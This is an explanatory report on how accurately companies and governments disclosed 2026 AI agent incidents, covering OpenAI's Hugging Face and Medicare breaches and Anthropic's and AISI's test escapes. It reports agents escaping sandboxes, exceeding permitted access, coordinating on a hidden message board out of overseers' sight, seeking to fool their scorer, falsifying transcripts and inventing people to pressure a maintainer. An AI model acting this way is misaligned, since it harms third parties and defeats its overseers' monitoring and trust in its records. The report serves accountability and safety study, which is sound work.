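# The accuracy of official reports of AI incidents: companies, governments and public trust

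## What is an AI incident, and who tells the public about it?

An artificial intelligence (AI) incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes harm or breaches limits people have set on it. For example, a drafting tool might invent a court ruling that a lawyer then cites to a judge. The public usually learns of an incident from the organisation responsible, whether that is the company that built the system, the government agency that ran it, or the defence ministry whose forces used it. That organisation's version of what happened is the official account. Official accounts drew new attention in the summer of 2026, when two companies and a British government institute disclosed that AI models being tested had acted against real people and organisations.

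All three disclosures concerned agents. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. One example is a coding assistant that reads a bug report, edits the program and runs the tests. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them from reaching outside systems, such as a virtual machine with no internet connection. An agent escape occurs when an agent gets out of its sandbox or acts on outside systems without permission. OpenAI's models did this when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, are frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

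Companies do not all define a sandbox escape the same way. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic counts an incident as a sandbox escape only if a model exploits a flaw in the sandbox to reach systems it should not. By that definition, a model that gets out through a connection someone forgot to close has not escaped, so a company could accurately report "no sandbox escapes" while the model is attacking strangers' computers.

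A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, they usually leave the event out, because a built-in safeguard worked.

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Their working definition includes near misses. The OECD, in *Name it to tame it*, uses "incident" only for actual harm and "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to harm. A definition limited to actual harm would exclude several cases from 2026 in which AI agents plainly broke the limits set on them but investigators found no harm.

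### The path of a report

After someone detects an event, the organisation works out internally what happened, then notifies those affected, any regulator entitled to know, and finally the public. Two accounts from July and August 2026 are detailed enough to trace most of these steps.

The first is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had set Claude models a standard hacking exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. Claude models then broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI published its account of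 the Hugging Face attack on 21 July.

The second is *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed when data began leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

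| Step | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Event | From April 2026 | 25 to 28 July 2026 |
| Detection | 23 July | 28 July; all runs stopped within an hour |
| Internal finding | 24 July: three incidents in 141,006 test runs | Following days: 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of 122 runs |
| Notification of those affected | 27 July; one of the three organisations still unreached on 30 July | Before publication; no date given |
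| Notification of a regulator | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Public disclosure | 30 July | By 6 August |

The last date comes from *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026), a news story published on 6 August.

Almost every row of the table depended on a decision by the organisation responsible. Anthropic held the transcripts, chose which runs to search, decided what qualified as an incident, and picked the day and wording of the disclosure. The two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Outsiders did see parts of what happened. PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, automatically removed a malicious package that Claude had uploaded, after about an hour and 15 installations. In the British case, the maintainer publicly challenged the suspicious code. But a registry that deletes one bad package among many has no way of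 knowing that it came from a frontier developer's test, and only the developer could make that connection.

There are four kinds of official source: developers, government AI institutes, civilian agencies and defence ministries. Some civilian agencies run AI systems themselves, and others collect reports from companies, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles does for driverless cars. Defence ministries have the most control over the evidence, because they can classify the records of their own operations. A government source can also be involved in the incident it reports. In July, AISI did the testing, operated the agents and reported what went wrong.

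News coverage provides less independent confirmation than it appears to, because twenty outlets repeating a company's account would still be relying on one source. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), for example, attributes the central facts to what "the company said", as it should, because nobody else had them at the time.

### How an account can fail, and how to test it

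An organisation's account of an incident can fall short in four ways. First, the organisation may miss the incident, as Anthropic did for about three months. Second, it may know about the incident and withhold it. Clear examples are scarce because successful concealment leaves no evidence to cite, but companies have a clear motive, since their written records of harms can end up in the hands of people suing them, as McGregor (2026) points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. Third, it may report late, though how late depends largely on whether the delay is counted from the incident or from its discovery. Anthropic told the victims three days after it had identified the incidents and about three months after the first of them. Fourth, it may describe the event wrongly. The familiar way is to play the event down, but organisations also exaggerate, for instance if a developer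 finds that an alarming story advertises a powerful product.

The best way to judge the accuracy of an official report is to compare the first statement with the later record, claim by claim and date by date. Anthropic's July post is a good example because the company kept investigating and published again in September. It reported three incidents in July. After a far larger search, the total was four by September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Both times, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that left the internet connected. The later record gave the least support to its July claim about the models themselves. Anthropic had considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the software and procedures around the models were more at fault than the models' own dispositions.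 In September it called the models' actions "misaligned". Its researchers also edited a transcript to add stronger signs that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 then acknowledged a greater chance of real harm, but it still attacked.

The claims in the July post need to be judged separately, because the count was incomplete, the stated cause held up, and the interpretation leaned in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic also deserves credit for promising corrections in the post and for providing the evidence against its own first reading. The method can measure accuracy but not motive, since an honest first statement can be wrong when the investigation is only a week old. It also needs a later record to compare with. AISI published a follow-up on 23 October, but many organisations never return to the subject.

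Public trust in a source also differs from its trustworthiness. Trust is what people believe about the source, and surveys can measure it. Trustworthiness depends on the source's record, which can only be judged by comparing its statements with later evidence. An organisation that admits more may lose public confidence by doing so, while a well-liked one can keep confidence it has not earned.

### What the public databases can and cannot count

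It would be easier to judge official accounts if an independent register of incidents existed to check them against. Three public collections come closest.

The AI Incident Database grew out of work that McGregor began in late 2018 and is modelled on aviation's accident archives. Members of the public submit news stories, court filings and company disclosures, and human editors group them into incidents. By October 2025 it held about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 362 incidents added for 2025, up from 233 the year before, and notes a tilt towards English-language media and prominent cases. The editors record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true. They prefer to base an entry on a primary document, which may well be the company's own disclosure, although Atherton and McGregor caution that such sources can be "self-protective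 about responsibility". They also normally exclude failures that stay inside testing. Anthropic, for example, has reported that its models used various sandbox misconfigurations without compromising anything outside, and the public knows this only because the company chose to disclose it.

The OECD's monitor collects incidents more broadly and with far less human judgement. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service gathers more than 150,000 news articles a day and clusters them into events, and language models then sort the AI-related ones into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. The OECD does not verify the articles. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026. The system collects articles for only four days after an event, and writes its summary when it first adds the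 entry. It is likely to record any later coverage as a separate event, so a correction published about two months after the first statement, like Anthropic's, would probably never be added to the original entry. The AI Incident Database handles corrections better, since its editors attach later reports to the existing incident.

The third collection, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, uses language models to classify the entries in the AI Incident Database by type of risk and severity of harm. It gathers no reports of its own, so it has the same gaps as that database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two expert reviewers rated the severity of the same ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The sample is tiny, but if two specialists with identical documents differ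 that much over how bad an event was, a company's own description of its severity deserves some caution.

None of the three can show how many incidents go unreported, and the people who run them say so. Those who run the AI Incident Database describe its contents as representative of "public incidents" only. The OECD says in *AI Incidents* that it starts from press reports because many other incidents never become public. Estimating how many incidents are missing requires a field where the law forces companies to report, such as driverless cars in California. Companies testing them on public roads there must report collisions to the Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and must also report the miles their cars drive.

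*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares those mandatory reports with the AI Incident Database's entries on autonomous vehicles from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never showed more than 4 incidents in a month, while the department's files showed as many as 22 collisions. Some of the difference arises because the state counts minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. If the press simply left out a steady share of collisions, the two counts would still rise and fall together, but their correlation was only 0.123, where 1 would mean moving in perfect step and 0 no linear relationship. Allowing for slow reporting raised it to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. With so few incidents a month, chance alone would weaken any correlation, so the result does not prove the database useless for spotting trends. But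 it shows that press-based counts can miss the pattern as well as the total, even in an industry that journalists watch closely.

Abraham and colleagues also point out that a rise in raw counts may mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, that more people are using them, or that journalists have grown more interested. Readers cannot tell which from the count alone, and the increase from 233 to 362 is compatible with all three explanations. People still want the numbers, and Abraham and colleagues describe how an informal post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline reported such fraud on an industrial scale and called the blog post a "study".

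Developers are best placed to fill the gap, but so far they have not. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) drew on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to examine what 13 organisations disclose about the effects of their models. These include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, and Smith (2026) gives the full list in *Report on foundation model impacts released*. Over the year, the leading organisations made moderate progress on reporting incidents and policy violations, and the rest made limited progress. Providers report child sexual abuse material, and some voluntarily share security incidents, but nobody outside the companies knows how common other misuse, serious incidents and harm in general are. The Partnership also found that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly send information to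 recipients privately, which may help a regulator but leaves the public with the official account.

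## Did OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack hold up?

On 21 July, under the heading *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. This central admission was correct, and OpenAI made it one day after working out the connection. Other parts of the announcement have held up less well. Later evidence pointed mostly to a different motive from the one OpenAI gave. OpenAI also implied that its own security team had caught the attack, and it left out things its staff already knew, such as the agents' takeover of part of its research systems. Outsiders can check the announcement unusually well because Hugging Face, OpenAI and two outside research groups later published detailed accounts.

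### From May to July

The trouble began in training runs two months before the attack. Most of what the public knows about that period comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. OpenAI's agents installed software through Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog, so that they would not need a direct internet connection. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive links it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed, but the attempt left a file there. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a protein database file, left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until Artifactory became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

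By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access at about that time. Also on 26 May, agents on an unrelated task used leaked user credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, though OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July attack.

On 26 June agents gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. They also recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test.

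The agents' activity overloaded Artifactory on 4 July and caused an outage. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, discovered the administrator-level compromise, took the affected system offline and reported the flaw to JFrog. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board.

Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data proving that it got in. On 10 July an agent working on the test found 14 exposed Hugging Face user credentials and shared them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July,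 but the agents kept attacking OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, counted more than 17,000 recorded events and said it had informed law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible, and suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. The model mainly responsible turned out to be an internal OpenAI research model. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

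On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials in its research systems, but its staff saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face to have them cancelled. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI discovered through this exchange that it was responsible. The public announcement followed on 21 July.

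### The first statement beside the later record

The fuller story took another five weeks to come out. On 27 July, Hugging Face published a technical reconstruction covering about 17,600 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That count fits the figure in Hugging Face's first disclosure. On 28 and 29 July, OpenAI added updates above its statement. It appears to have left the original wording alone, since the statement still contains the passages that Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quoted on the day it was released.

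On 5 August two OpenAI researchers told the Black Hat security conference about the earlier breach of the company's own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report and a shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the safety research group Redwood Research published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

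| Question | OpenAI's statement of 21 July | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents? | No number | About 1,200 on the message board, about 700 of them in the attack (METR) |
| How long did it last? | No dates | 9 to 13 July at Hugging Face (noze); unauthorised activity inside OpenAI from May to 19 July (OpenAI, August) |
| What was the motive? | To obtain test solutions | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked and trick it (METR) |
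| Which other services did the agents reach? | None mentioned | Four accounts on four other services (OpenAI, 28 July) |
| What happened to OpenAI's own systems? | Agents moved through its "research testing environment" to reach the internet | An outage on 4 July and full administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July (OpenAI, August) |
| When did OpenAI know? | No date; its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" | Warning signs in late May and on 27 June; an alert on 19 July; the link to Hugging Face on 20 July (OpenAI, August) |

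Several claims not in the table held up. OpenAI's models carried out the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol took part, and the agents exploited previously unknown flaws at both companies. OpenAI also acknowledged from the start that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion before the two companies spoke. It labelled its findings preliminary and promised a fuller report, which it delivered. One description needed correcting within a week. The statement referred to "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounded like a product on its way to customers, but OpenAI explained on 28 July that the model was a research prototype never intended for release.

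The sentence in OpenAI's statement about discovering "this anomalous activity" internally is the hardest to defend. It directly follows a description of how the models got into Hugging Face's servers, so an ordinary reader would conclude that OpenAI's security team had noticed that attack. But the attack had ended six days before OpenAI's alert, which concerned OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI acknowledged in August that nothing on 19 July had pointed to Hugging Face. The sentence is true only if "this anomalous activity" means something other than what the previous sentence described.

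The statement also made the problem look narrower than it was. OpenAI said it had deliberately turned off its usual safeguards to measure hacking ability, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, spoke of a "significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). This suggests a dangerous test that got out of hand, but the agents had first built a message board and broken out to the internet during training, on tasks as ordinary as filling in a spreadsheet. OpenAI did call in the statement for stronger alignment (training models to act as their developers intend), so it was not treating the matter purely as a security lapse. But it said in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it was updating in September, that it had initially understood the incident "primarily as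 a security issue".

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI first said that the models were trying to get the answers, writing that "all evidence suggests" they were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". METR and Redwood came to a different conclusion after three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI, on terms agreed with the company. The researchers used about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the message board.

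OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Roughly 1,200 of them found the main board and used it between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. The work was surprisingly organised. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and some agents risked ruining their own task to gather information for the others. Around 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

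Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Within hours of the board's creation, however, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting anything, so stealing answers would have gained them little. Their written reasoning focused instead on the risk that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

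OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack did not raise their scores.

METR's explanation is better supported than OpenAI's original one, though OpenAI's may still hold for some agents. METR wrote only that understanding the scorer "seemed" to be the primary motivation. Some agents searched outside services for solutions, and one downloaded a large private file belonging to a related test. By August, OpenAI's own publications contained support for both explanations. OpenAI still described the models in its technical report as trying to steal solutions from Hugging Face. It called looking up solutions "a primary driver" in a post published the same day, but also explained there that many agents had kept attacking days after they had the right flag.

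For a company that relies on automated checks, hundreds of agents cooperating to deceive whatever checks their work is a more serious problem than one agent stealing an answer key to cheat on a test. This is true even though METR found that the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not human reviewers.

### What OpenAI knew on 21 July

OpenAI could hardly have given the number of agents in its first statement. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 worth of computing to analyse the transcripts and the board, and revised their findings substantially as OpenAI gave them more data. OpenAI probably could not have known the true motive then either, because finding it required analysing the agents' reasoning across all those transcripts. Its mistake was to write "all evidence suggests" a day after it had connected the two incidents, when its staff had examined only a small part of the evidence.

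Ignorance is less likely to explain OpenAI's other omissions. According to the technical report, in the first hours of 20 July OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that agents were using to exchange messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. They had also identified an account on another company's service where agents were storing stolen material. So OpenAI knew before it published that its agents had been communicating, had seized control of some of its own systems, and had used at least one other outside service. It mentioned none of this on 21 July, beyond the vague reference to movement through its testing environment. It also left out the security incident it had opened on 5 July and the date it had linked its models to the attack.

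OpenAI had some reason to be brief. It was still fixing the vulnerabilities the agents had used, and publishing technical details too early can help other attackers. But it could have said that the agents had cooperated, or that it had dealt with a related compromise two weeks before, without revealing how to repeat the attack. Its update of 28 July disclosed the four accounts on other services but still left out the message board and the earlier compromise. Both became public on 5 August, at the Black Hat talk.

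OpenAI's 28 July update also gave a carefully limited assurance that no model planned for upcoming release had been "involved in exploiting Hugging Face". The later record supports that statement as written. However, OpenAI did not add until August that a third internal model, from the same family as its next release, Astra, had regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI stressed that this was a separate model, with different final training, and that it too was not meant for release. The information would still have been relevant to a reader in July who wanted to know whether OpenAI's next product might behave this way.

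It is less clear what OpenAI's leaders knew about the early warnings. An internal team saw the message board in May and responders saw it again on 27 June, but OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about it. The people who wrote the July statement may not have known either, and OpenAI has not said when they found out. If the warnings never reached them, the omission was honest, but it resulted from the poor internal reporting that had let the problem grow.

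OpenAI's August publications give some early warnings more prominence than others. The late-May sighting is in both the technical report and the post. The alert of 27 June, when staff understood much of what was happening and let the test continue, is only in the report, where it gets one paragraph and is missing from the table of key events. OpenAI also wrote in the report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the post that they "should have".

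Press summaries made the order of events even less clear. According to the summary line of *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI saw models escape in late May and let the evaluation run. The documented decision to let a test continue came a month later.

### Records the agents had altered

All these accounts depend on records of what the agents did, and the agents had tampered with some of those records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined, at least 96, were falsified in places. All the falsification it found was small in scale and consisted of obvious tests. METR could not rule out subtler cases, because a successful forgery would leave little trace. Its automated search had also missed some tampering that its researchers found in other ways.

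OpenAI described the problem in more reassuring terms, writing that none of the tampering attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But METR found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI had supplied, which METR took to be the real record. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different set of logs, but the technical report doesn't specify whether they do. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was not part of METR's task.

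The evidence had other gaps. Most transcripts were missing small pieces, often because of system resets, and METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, the day after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster it ran on, so the agents could in principle have edited or deleted messages, though METR thought this unlikely. METR also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It reported that these reviewers made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing, and it could not rule out that they had misled it.

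OpenAI's account can be no more reliable than the logs behind it, and those logs are better for some events than for others. Hugging Face kept its own records of the attack on its own machines, and they broadly agree with OpenAI's. The agents also seem not to have altered their written reasoning, which is how investigators learned about much of the tampering. But the public has only OpenAI's word for what happened before 7 July and after 13 July, and agents had the most power over OpenAI's systems in the later period.

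Some of OpenAI's claims about its safeguards also lack outside confirmation. For instance, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved the monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour, so the comparison makes them look better than they are.

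### What came out after 26 August, and what OpenAI volunteered

The August reports left gaps in the account. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. According to METR's summary, the prompt told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. That makes it hard to blame the attack on an ambiguous instruction, but outsiders cannot rule that out without the full text. Forlini also objected that the technical report contained no real examples of the agents' messages, although OpenAI had included several in its accompanying post. OpenAI did not name the company it called "Organization 1", whose service the agents had used for storage, or explain why the late-May sighting had led to no action. It said it was still reviewing how its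 staff had responded.

The largest gap in OpenAI's account concerned other victims. On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that models had used exposed credentials on other services in "a small number of cases", including "a few accounts" in evaluations unrelated to Hugging Face. On 7 September, *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) reported an incident that OpenAI had not made public. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that it had notified dozens of third parties about misaligned activity by its models during training and testing, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), a news summary of the company's page. The cases included agents getting past access controls and posting unwanted material on other people's sites.

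In August, OpenAI said that the Hugging Face events did not affect customer data. An update on 25 September added that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and that OpenAI was removing user images posted to hosting sites. Both statements may be accurate, because the September review covered far more activity, but the August statement would have misled anyone who took it as a general assurance.

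OpenAI's 28 July statement that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion has so far held up in this wider search. OpenAI repeated the claim in September, after it had identified many more cases. Outsiders cannot yet verify it, because OpenAI is both conducting the search and judging the severity of what it finds.

OpenAI volunteered much of this information. Probably no law required it to publish a 37-page technical report, and Constantin notes that Europe's rules may not cover the research model. There is also no clear sign that OpenAI had to present its failures at a security conference or give METR more than a thousand transcripts.

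OpenAI did face pressure. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, sidestepped journalists' questions, and the next day Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding details. The July admission deserves only moderate credit. The blogger thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, commended OpenAI for disclosing quickly once it knew, but added that Hugging Face had by then gone to the authorities. Hugging Face also had the name of an OpenAI server in its files, so its investigators might well have identified the attacker without a confession. OpenAI's disclosure of the warnings of late May and 27 June is better evidence of candour, because they made the company look worse and existed only in its internal records, where nobody outside would have known to ask for them.

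## How long do companies and governments take to tell those affected?

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its earlier training and testing runs and found that its agents had also acted without permission on Australian government websites. In the most serious case, an agent got into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, and the government took another 14 days to tell the public.

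This case is unusually well documented. On 23 November 2026 Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament at a senator's request. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, bases its timeline on those documents and gives the times of some events to the minute.

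### From the breach to the announcement

According to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI had asked the agent to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was experimental, meant only for internal use, and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. When it had trouble finding the figures, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then turned to the Medicare portal and got in at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June, Australian eastern time. It was still 18 June in the United States, which is the date most news reports give.

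OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. At 2.42 am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs about security flaws. It explained that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email that day. The agency's cybersecurity team found it at 2.12 pm on Friday 11 September, during a daily check of the inbox, and started verifying the flaw the following Monday. The team confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* (2026) reported that the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, on the same day.

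The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke to Sam Altman and then announced the breach on 24 September.

| Interval | Dates (Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Event to discovery | 19 June to 12 August | 54 at most |
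| Discovery to notification | 12 August to 10 September | 29 at least |
| Event to notification | 19 June to 10 September | 83 |
| Notification to public disclosure | 10 to 24 September | 14 |
| Event to public disclosure | 19 June to 24 September | 97 |

The first two figures are limits because OpenAI may have found the breach some days before 12 August. *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks incidents involving AI agents, gives the time from event to notification as 84 days. This is the time from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

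### Who added the delay

Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, whose server was breached, noticed the intrusion for about the first seven weeks. OpenAI had a record of its agent's actions but was not looking for this kind of behaviour until the Hugging Face attack gave it a reason to. Albanese said the government's inquiry would examine why Australian security agencies had not detected the breach, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), an Associated Press report.

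OpenAI alone was responsible for the delay over the next 29 days. It then made matters worse by writing to the kind of inbox that researchers use to report weaknesses they have found, even though its own model had already exploited this weakness on a government server. OpenAI also had better ways to reach the government. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Altman earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the incident, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny summarises. OpenAI's security team had already written up the breach by then, though Altman may not have known about it.

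The government was responsible for most of the final 14 days of delay. Nobody read the email for a day and a half. Services Australia then took four days to confirm the flaw, partly because of a weekend. The Prime Minister's office learned of it four days later, and the public found out five days after that.

Gallagher said the government waited because it was not confident it knew what the agent had been doing until the technical briefing on 22 September. That is a fair reason for not making a public statement on 15 September. But OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email, and the Guardian reported that Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September. A prompt phone call might have settled the question a week sooner.

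The tabled messages show that government staff were worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. They had some reason to worry, because in mid-September OpenAI said it was introducing a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models acted without authorisation, so it might well have published something about Australia. An early announcement could have drawn attackers to a portal that technicians were still securing. Ministers would also have been embarrassed to learn of a breach of Medicare's website from a company's blog.

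Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to inform the government, and criticised how it did so. He was right on both counts, since OpenAI caused at least 29 of the roughly 43 days between its discovery and the public announcement. The remaining two weeks got much less attention when he made the breach public. The government later studied its own part. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* covered how agencies escalate incidents and share information with each other.

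### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and the government agree that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare statistics portal in June and retrieved some material that was not public, and that OpenAI gave notice on 10 September. Both say they know of no access to personal medical records. Outsiders could not confirm this when Bot Mutiny reviewed the case in early October, because neither side had released the agent's activity logs.

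The accounts differ on what the agent wrote to the server. OpenAI's email mentioned "a small test file" that the model had created and then read back. Albanese told reporters that the agent had written data to the government's database, while Australian officials said it wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database entry. OpenAI acknowledged in its public statement on 28 September that the model "wrote files", in the plural.

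The Record, a cybersecurity news site, examined archived versions of the portal and suggested that the files may have been chart images, which the portal had generated for every chart request since at least 2018. If so, the agent left behind only what an ordinary visitor would have. The Record also found that the site had allowed guest access since March 2025 and that the page's own code sent queries to an address that required no login. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told The Record that it was "still unclear" whether the event counted as a hack.

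However, the chart theory fits poorly with OpenAI's email. A program that creates a test file and reads it back is usually checking whether it can write to a server, and automatically generated chart images would not look like that. The Record also published its analysis before OpenAI admitted that the model had run commands and retrieved credentials. Guest access alone would not explain those actions.

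OpenAI's statements about credentials conflict too. In an email on 10 September, it wrote that its review had found "no evidence" that the model accessed any. On 24 September a spokesperson said the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. On 28 September OpenAI said the model had retrieved credentials and internal files and reviewed source code. OpenAI may have found the new evidence after sending the email, in which case the first notice was honest but wrong. The mistake still mattered, because an agency that knows someone has taken its credentials should replace them immediately.

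The government gave a more reassuring account than OpenAI did of how the agents had used the websites of three other public bodies. Marles said on 24 September that these interactions appeared to be "entirely normal" and had involved only public information. Four days later, OpenAI said that agents had found an exposed access key at the Victorian Department of Health and used it to retrieve survey statistics and configuration details. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model had obtained system settings and operational logs through a public mapping tool. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents had tried to get past access controls and failed.

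OpenAI said it was unclear how much of the Victorian material should have been accessible, so Marles may have been partly right. But an attempt to bypass access controls is not "entirely normal". OpenAI's public account of this was fuller than the government's and reflected worse on the company.

### OpenAI's reason for waiting, and its promises

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for both the unauthorised access and its response. It said it had meant to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, as Tilo reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia for AI breaches* (2026).

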